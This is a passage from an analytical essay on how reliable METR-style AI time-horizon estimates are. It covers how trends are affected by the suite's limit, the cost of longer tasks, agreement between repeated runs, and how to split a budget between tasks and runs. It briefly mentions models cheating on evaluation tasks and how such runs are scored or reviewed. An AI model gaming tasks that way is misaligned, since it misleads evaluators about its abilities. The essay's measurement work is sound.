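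GPT-5.6 Sol has a larger effect. With Mythos at 16 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol added as a June 2026 model, the doubling time is 4.7 months if cheating counts as failure, 3.0 months if METR discards the cheating runs, and 2.4 months if cheating counts as success. If the trend includes only models that set a new record, GPT-5.6 Sol is excluded at its 11.3-hour estimate, which returns the doubling time to 3.9 months, but included at its 71-hour estimate.

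The choice matters more once several models in a row exceed the limit. Suppose horizons double every four months, and models released four months apart have horizons of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. A suite that stops at 16 hours records the last two as "at least 16". Treating those as exactly 16 stretches the estimated doubling time to 6.4 months, a false slowdown caused by the suite's limit. Leaving them out or censoring them gives the correct 4 months, but only because growth continued at the same rate, and neither method would detect an acceleration.

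Leaving models out also biases the trend when the estimates are noisy. A model with a true horizon near 16 hours is dropped from the fit if its estimate happens to land above the limit and kept if it lands below, which pulls down the recent end of the trend line. Models can also be missing from the published data. METR publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate, and in August 2026 its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without one. METR attributes gaps like these to limited capacity, but a model that is hard to measure is also more likely to be a strong one.

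An analyst can avoid choosing between the three treatments by fitting the trend and the models' task results together, as Moss did. A model that passes nearly all the long tasks then raises the trend as much as its results justify, and the analyst doesn't have to reduce those results to a point estimate or a bound first. The fit still depends on assumptions about the shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks and about how to score cheating.

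### What longer tasks cost

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people 8 hours or less, and that METR must build much longer ones. The April forum post called for tasks of 16 hours to 5 days and asked why METR, which has the money, had not already made them.

One reason may be the amount of human work required, which can be roughly estimated. Extending the suite from 16 to 160 hours at the density of its existing hours-long tasks, about 10 per unit of ln t, would take 23 new tasks. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they would average 62 hours each, and one attempt at every task would take about 1,400 hours. Collecting three successful baselines per task would take about 8,600 hours if half of all attempts failed after a similar amount of time. METR's whole first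 suite needed 2,529 hours. At a doubling time of four months, the horizon would reach the new ceiling in about 13 months, and the intervals would still extend a factor of 2 or more each way.

Money is not the only obstacle to building longer tasks. METR requires a task to be coherent and hard to split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems. One commenter on the forum post expected tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time, and also less valid, since most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained. The commenter argued that maintaining time horizons in their original form would eventually stop being worthwhile.

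METR had also worked with Epoch AI to build MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks in which an agent reimplements existing software. In April 2026 Epoch announced that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job Epoch believes would take an engineer weeks. According to the METR staff member in the thread, the MirrorCode tasks turned out to be less representative than those in the existing suite, and models had partly saturated them before development was finished.

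Others have estimated horizons beyond the longest tasks by extrapolating from broader measures. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index internal to Anthropic to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates carry all the uncertainty in the horizons used to calibrate them, and extrapolation adds more. For a model 10 points above the calibrated range, the five-point rule gives a horizon 4 times as long as the one at the top of the range. The multiple would be 5.7 if the true figure were four points per doubling, and 3.2 if it were six.

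Naam himself objects that horizons on clean test tasks overstate what models do in real work. Using internal data published by OpenAI and Google, he calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolations give lengths 33 and 41 times greater, respectively. Part of the gap is a difference in units, because METR bases task lengths on the time taken by people who are new to a project. The rest concerns what the horizon means outside the test suite, which intervals for the horizon don't account for.

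### The November 2026 suite

By September, METR was using other kinds of evidence for new models. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on five demanding tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports on the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, crediting The Information for the figures. Faisal writes that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That is between METR's January estimates of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024.

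The update's longer tasks raise the ceiling, but they move the uncertainty to the human times, which Faisal reports are mostly estimates in the new suite. If the errors in these estimates are as large as Barry found for researchers' estimates in TH1.1, and about 20 tasks determine the horizon, independent errors alone would shift it by a factor of up to about 1.6 in either direction. An error shared by all the estimates would not average out across tasks.

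## October and November 2026: what repeated runs of the same task show

Running a model more often on the existing tasks would barely narrow the intervals, because a model's runs on the same task usually either all succeed or all fail. Extra runs take only computing time and some checking, while adding long tasks takes METR a great deal of human work. METR's six runs per task come to about 1,000 runs for a new model, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

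### How often runs agree

Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of runs in METR's data were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. They calculated the 60% by treating each run as an independent draw with the success probability that the common-slope logistic curve predicts for that model and task.

Even the 60% is high because most tasks are far from any one model's horizon. Eight independent runs all succeed 85% of the time if each has a 98% chance of success, but they all get the same result less than 1% of the time if each has a 50% chance. Tasks near the horizon provide most of the information about it, and in METR's GPT-5 example, runs mostly agree on those tasks too.

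Measuring success on several runs in a row gives a similar result. A preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría estimates the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. On average across models, this length is 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on TH1 and 2.4 times shorter on TH1.1. The two lengths would be equal if runs of the same task always had the same outcome. If runs were independent, each would need an 84% success rate for all four to succeed half the time, which would make the length eight times shorter at a slope of 0.8.

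Repeated runs usually agree on other benchmarks too. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed every run on 83 tasks and passed every run on 10, so results were unanimous on 73% of tasks. If every run had the same 19.5% chance of success, results would have been unanimous on about 18%. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, and all five runs got the same score on 48 of them.

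### What extra runs are worth

For a success rate p and run correlation ρ, the average of n runs of one task has variance

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Single runs of m different tasks would give an average with variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of runs:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) makes it possible to estimate ρ. The paper is mainly about whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works through a task, which Zhao tests by comparing how often one run succeeds with how often two runs both succeed. At a model's horizon, two runs of a random task would both succeed 25% of the time if they were independent and 50% of the time if they always agreed. Zhao's fitted values for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1 imply about 45%, so ρ is about (0.45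 − 0.25)/0.25, or 0.8. The same calculation gives values between 0.56 and 0.85 for the other models with horizons above 100 minutes. The 0.8 is only a rough estimate, since the value for Opus 4.5 on TH1 is 0.70.

The table uses ρ = 0.8 and a model whose 95% interval extends a factor of 2 each way with eight runs per task.

| Runs per task | Effective number of runs | Factor each way |
|---|---|---|
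| 1 | 1.00 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 2.06 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 2.02 |
| 8 | 1.21 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 1.23 | 1.99 |
| Unlimited | 1.25 | 1.98 |

Doubling the runs from eight to sixteen narrows the interval by less than 1%, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce the factor from 2 to 1.63. Unlimited runs would help only as much as adding 3% more tasks, or about five tasks in TH1.1, excluding the very short SWAA tasks.

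Repeated runs reduce variance more when the results of many tasks change from run to run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) works through a case in which the success rates of the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which corresponds to ρ = 1/3. Four runs per question then halve the variance compared with one run, and unlimited runs cut it by two-thirds. With ρ = 0.8, unlimited runs cut it by only a fifth.

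Nguyen and Fithian build this discount into the statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty. In an ordinary binomial model, every run of a task with a predicted success rate of 50% is a fair coin toss. Their beta-binomial model instead draws a success rate for each pairing of an AI model with a task from a beta distribution around the predicted rate, and uses it for all runs of that pairing. With a predicted rate of 50% and ρ = 0.8, most of the drawn rates are close to 0 or 1. If the first run succeeds, the second has a 90% chance of succeeding, and if the first seven succeed, the eighth has a 98% chance. The probability that all eight succeed is 37%, compared with 0.4% for coin tosses. The later successes therefore change the estimate of the AI model's ability very little.

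METR's standard fit uses the success rate on each task, so it doesn't count repeated runs as extra evidence. A task with sixteen runs has the same weight as one with eight.

### Correlation given length and given difficulty

The run correlation depends on what the analyst knows about the task. Suppose half of the two-hour tasks are easy for their length, with an average success rate of 80%, and half are hard, with an average of 20%, and that within each half, two runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5. For someone who knows only that a task takes two hours, the average success rate p is 50%. The variance of the tasks' success rates is 0.09 from the gap between the halves plus 0.08 from differences within them, or 0.17. Dividing this by p(1 − p) = 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.68.

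In this example, eight runs give as much information as 1.8 independent runs if the analyst knows the task's difficulty, and 1.4 if the analyst knows only its length. The correlation given length is the relevant one for the width of a horizon interval, because a new task suite would contain different easy and hard tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's ρ is the correlation given difficulty. Their statistical model includes differences in difficulty as random effects, and ρ covers what remains, such as one AI model doing well on a task that is hard for most others. Zhao makes the same distinction and warns that the two correlations can't be compared directly.

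The correlations on the other two benchmarks use a third baseline, the overall success rate. For the small coding agent, variation within tasks is 34% of the variance that independent runs would have, so ρ is about 0.66. For GPT-6 Astra, the counts imply a ρ of about 0.93. Some of this correlation comes from differences in task length, which METR's curve takes into account.

In METR's March 2026 analysis, Barry also tried a beta-binomial version of the logistic curve, with the correlation between runs of the same task, given its length, set to 0.1 rather than estimated. At that value, eight runs provide as much information as 4.7 independent ones. Zhao's data suggest that the equivalent for recent models is between 1.2 and 1.6, so this version weighted repeated runs far too heavily.

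### Runs launched together

Runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the task. If the service hosting a model has a fault, all the runs in progress may fail, and their agreement would overstate how consistent the model is. Spreading the runs over several days would give more information.

Zhao tested for this in METR's public data, which include 24,008 runs for TH1.1 and 41,629 for TH1. (The two releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs.) Zhao grouped runs into batches by start time, with a new batch after any gap of an hour, then compared how often two runs in the same batch both succeed with how often two runs in different batches do. The difference is expressed as a fraction of the variation between runs of the same task, and it is zero if launching runs together has no effect.

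| Models | TH1 (95% interval) | TH1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | −0.04 (−0.18 to 0.09) |
| Horizon of 100 minutes or more | 0.17 (−0.43 to 0.82) | −0.11 (−0.35 to 0.07) |

None of the differences is distinguishable from zero, but the test would probably miss a real one. In simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, the test detected the excess only 5% to 13% of the time. A test with no power would report an excess 5% of the time by chance.

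The low power matters more for Zhao's question about failure rates than for the width of the intervals, because an excess equal to 0.1 of the variation within tasks would move ρ only from 0.80 to 0.82. Comparing batches can't reveal a fault that affects every batch. For example, in February 2026, METR (2026) found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, an error that more runs would have repeated.

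Zhao computes intervals by resampling whole task families 1,000 times, keeping every task and run in a family together. This avoids METR's double counting of variation within families. Zhao also tested the intervals on simulated data with a known answer, and they contained the true value in 88% to 95% of simulations. METR's robustness checks include no such test. Zhao's result is weak evidence because there were only 40 simulations per setting. The intervals are also for Zhao's measure of how failure risk changes, not for the time horizon.

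### The same tasks on two systems

METR's January 2026 reruns of the TH1 tasks on Vivaria and Inspect show how much a horizon changes when the tasks stay the same. The horizons are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2 to 18.1) | 6.0 (2.8 to 12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29 to 94) | 59 (27 to 114) | +5% |
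| o3 | 94 (49 to 171) | 78 (39 to 150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56 to 247) | 164 (71 to 437) | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104 to 1,285) | 270 (106 to 1,258) | −7% |

Every estimate is well inside the other system's interval. The estimates typically change by a factor of about 1.28 (root mean square on the logarithmic scale). If each measurement contributes equally to that change, the runs and the system together account for about a sixth of the variance in the published intervals, and eliminating both sources would narrow the intervals by about 9%. Five pairs are too few to make these figures precise.

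Random variation between runs probably explains only part of the change. With eight runs per task, two measurements on the same tasks should typically differ by about 11% if ρ = 0.8 and by about 20% if ρ = 0.56. METR attributes GPT-4o's and o3's significantly higher scores on Vivaria to scaffold differences, including the prompts. The average score was higher on Vivaria for 51 tasks and on Inspect for 31, but only three of these differences were statistically significant.

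On the TH1.1 tasks, the two systems agreed much more closely. METR ran three models on both systems and got time horizons of 116 and 119 minutes for o3, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 6 and 5 for GPT-4o. The gap for o3 on the older tasks may have come from chance or from tasks that METR later repaired, and the horizons alone don't show which.

A change of a third is small compared with the published intervals but large enough to change rankings. On Vivaria, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was below GPT-5's 138 minutes, but its Inspect estimate would have put it ahead. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5's two estimates equals almost two months of progress.

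In its February note, METR compared scaffolds more directly by running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and comparing the results with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Claude Code produced a longer horizon than METR's scaffolds in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex did in 14.5%. Neither difference was significant at the usual 95% level, which would require a share below 2.5% or above 97.5%. Raising the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) barely changed the preliminary estimate.

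### Splitting a budget between tasks and runs

METR can spend money on new tasks or on more runs. Suppose each of N tasks costs C to build and time, each run costs c, and the model makes n runs per task. The total cost is N(C + nc). If B is the variance between tasks in their underlying success rates and W is the variance between runs of the same task, the variance of the average success rate is

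(B + W/n)/N

For a fixed budget, N is proportional to 1/(C + nc), so the best n minimises

(B + W/n)(C + nc) = BC + Wc + Bcn + WC/n

Only the last two terms depend on n. They have their smallest sum when they are equal, which gives

n = √(WC/(Bc))

Because B = ρp(1 − p) and W = (1 − ρ)p(1 − p), W/B = (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 0.25 when ρ = 0.8. If a task costs as much as 100 runs, n = √(0.25 × 100) = 5.

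| Cost of a task, in runs | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.67 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 22 | 16 | 11 |

Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how many measurements to take from each patient. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives an example in which each patient costs 60 units and each measurement costs 10. The optimum is 3.74 measurements per patient. A trial that takes four costs 8,400 units, compared with 8,640 for three and 12,180 for one.

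Small departures from the optimal number of runs per task have little effect on the standard error. If ρ = 0.8 and a task costs as much as 100 runs, the optimum is five runs per task. For the same budget, the standard error would be 2% larger with two runs per task, 0.5% larger with eight, and 3% larger with sixteen. METR's six to eight runs are therefore close to the best choice under these assumptions.

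The calculation changes when many models use the same tasks, because METR pays for each task once but pays for runs with every model. If 20 models share a task that costs as much as 100 runs, each model's share of that cost equals 5 runs, and the best n falls to about 1. If METR had spent less on runs from the start, it could have paid for more tasks.

Once the task suite is built, METR can choose only the number of runs. Making two runs per task instead of eight would cut the total by three-quarters and widen an interval from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2.06. Fewer runs per model might also let METR cover more models, although setting up a model and choosing a scaffold take time regardless of the number of runs.

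New tasks help most when they come from new families. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies this idea, which is standard in survey sampling, to benchmarks whose problems come from a few sources. The budget formula works here too, with families in place of tasks and tasks in place of runs. If a fifth of the variation lies between families, as in the earlier ten-family example, and a new family costs as much to design as one extra task, the best number of tasks per family is 2. In TH1.1, HCAST has 157 tasks in 69 families, or about 2.3 per family.

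### When long runs change the answer

Runs on longer tasks cost more because they use more tokens and people have to review more transcripts for cheating. If the cost of timing people grows at the same rate, the ratio of task cost to run cost, C/c, stays the same, and so does the best number of runs per task. But the ratio falls if METR replaces human baselines with estimates, as it reportedly did for most of the November 2026 suite. With ρ = 0.8, a single run per task is best whenever a task costs less than eight runs.

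With only one run per task, METR could still calculate a valid interval for a horizon. The scatter between tasks already includes the chance variation between runs, so an analyst can resample tasks and families without knowing ρ. But METR could not tell a model that reliably completes half the tasks from one that succeeds on each task half the time.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, show that a few repeats can recover much of that information. In their example, an evaluator plans five runs on each of 880 coding tasks but can do only 1,100 runs in total. The evaluator runs every task once and repeats 220 randomly chosen tasks, then uses the number of disagreements between the two runs to limit how far the score could be from that of the full 4,400 runs. On recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this gave narrower intervals than choosing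 runs at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The gain applies only to the score on those 880 tasks, so it would not narrow METR's intervals, which mostly reflect the choice of tasks.

Evaluators can use fewer runs by repeating only the tasks with uncertain results. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) gives every task a few pilot runs, then distributes the rest according to how much the pilot results varied. For a model like GPT-5 near its horizon, this would mean concentrating runs on the one-third of tasks with mixed results. With the same total number of runs, the interval would narrow by only about 2%, so the main benefit would be needing fewer runs.

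The stopping rule can bias the results, though. Suppose METR stopped after two runs if they agreed and made six more if they didn't, then averaged all the runs. A task with a true success rate of 90% would score 95% on average, and one with a rate of 10% would score 5%, so the fitted curve would be too steep. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* avoids this by fixing the weights of the pilot and follow-up runs in advance.

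Repeated runs matter more when comparing two models on the same tasks, because some of the variation between tasks cancels. If the two models' underlying success rates on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.8, only a fifth of B remains in the comparison. For a task that costs as much as 100 runs by each model, the best number of runs per task then rises from 5 to 11. With a correlation of 0.38, it is about 6.

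When the question is about a single task, the only way to reduce the uncertainty is to run that task more times. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested combinations of coding agents and AI models on one programming task. It estimates that detecting a particular model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and that telling the agents apart on one model would take roughly 39 to 113. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with one specific job needs that many runs, whereas METR needs only a few runs of each task because it averages over many tasks.
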